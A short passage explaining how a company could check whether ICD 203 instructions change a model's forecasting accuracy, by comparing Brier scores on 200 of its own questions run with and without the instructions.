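A company can test the effect of the ICD 203 instructions by running the model on 200 of its own forecasting questions, with and without the instructions, and asking for a percentage each time. Once the answers are known, it can compare the two sets of Brier scores. If the scores are the same, the instructions changed the wording of the forecasts but not their accuracy.
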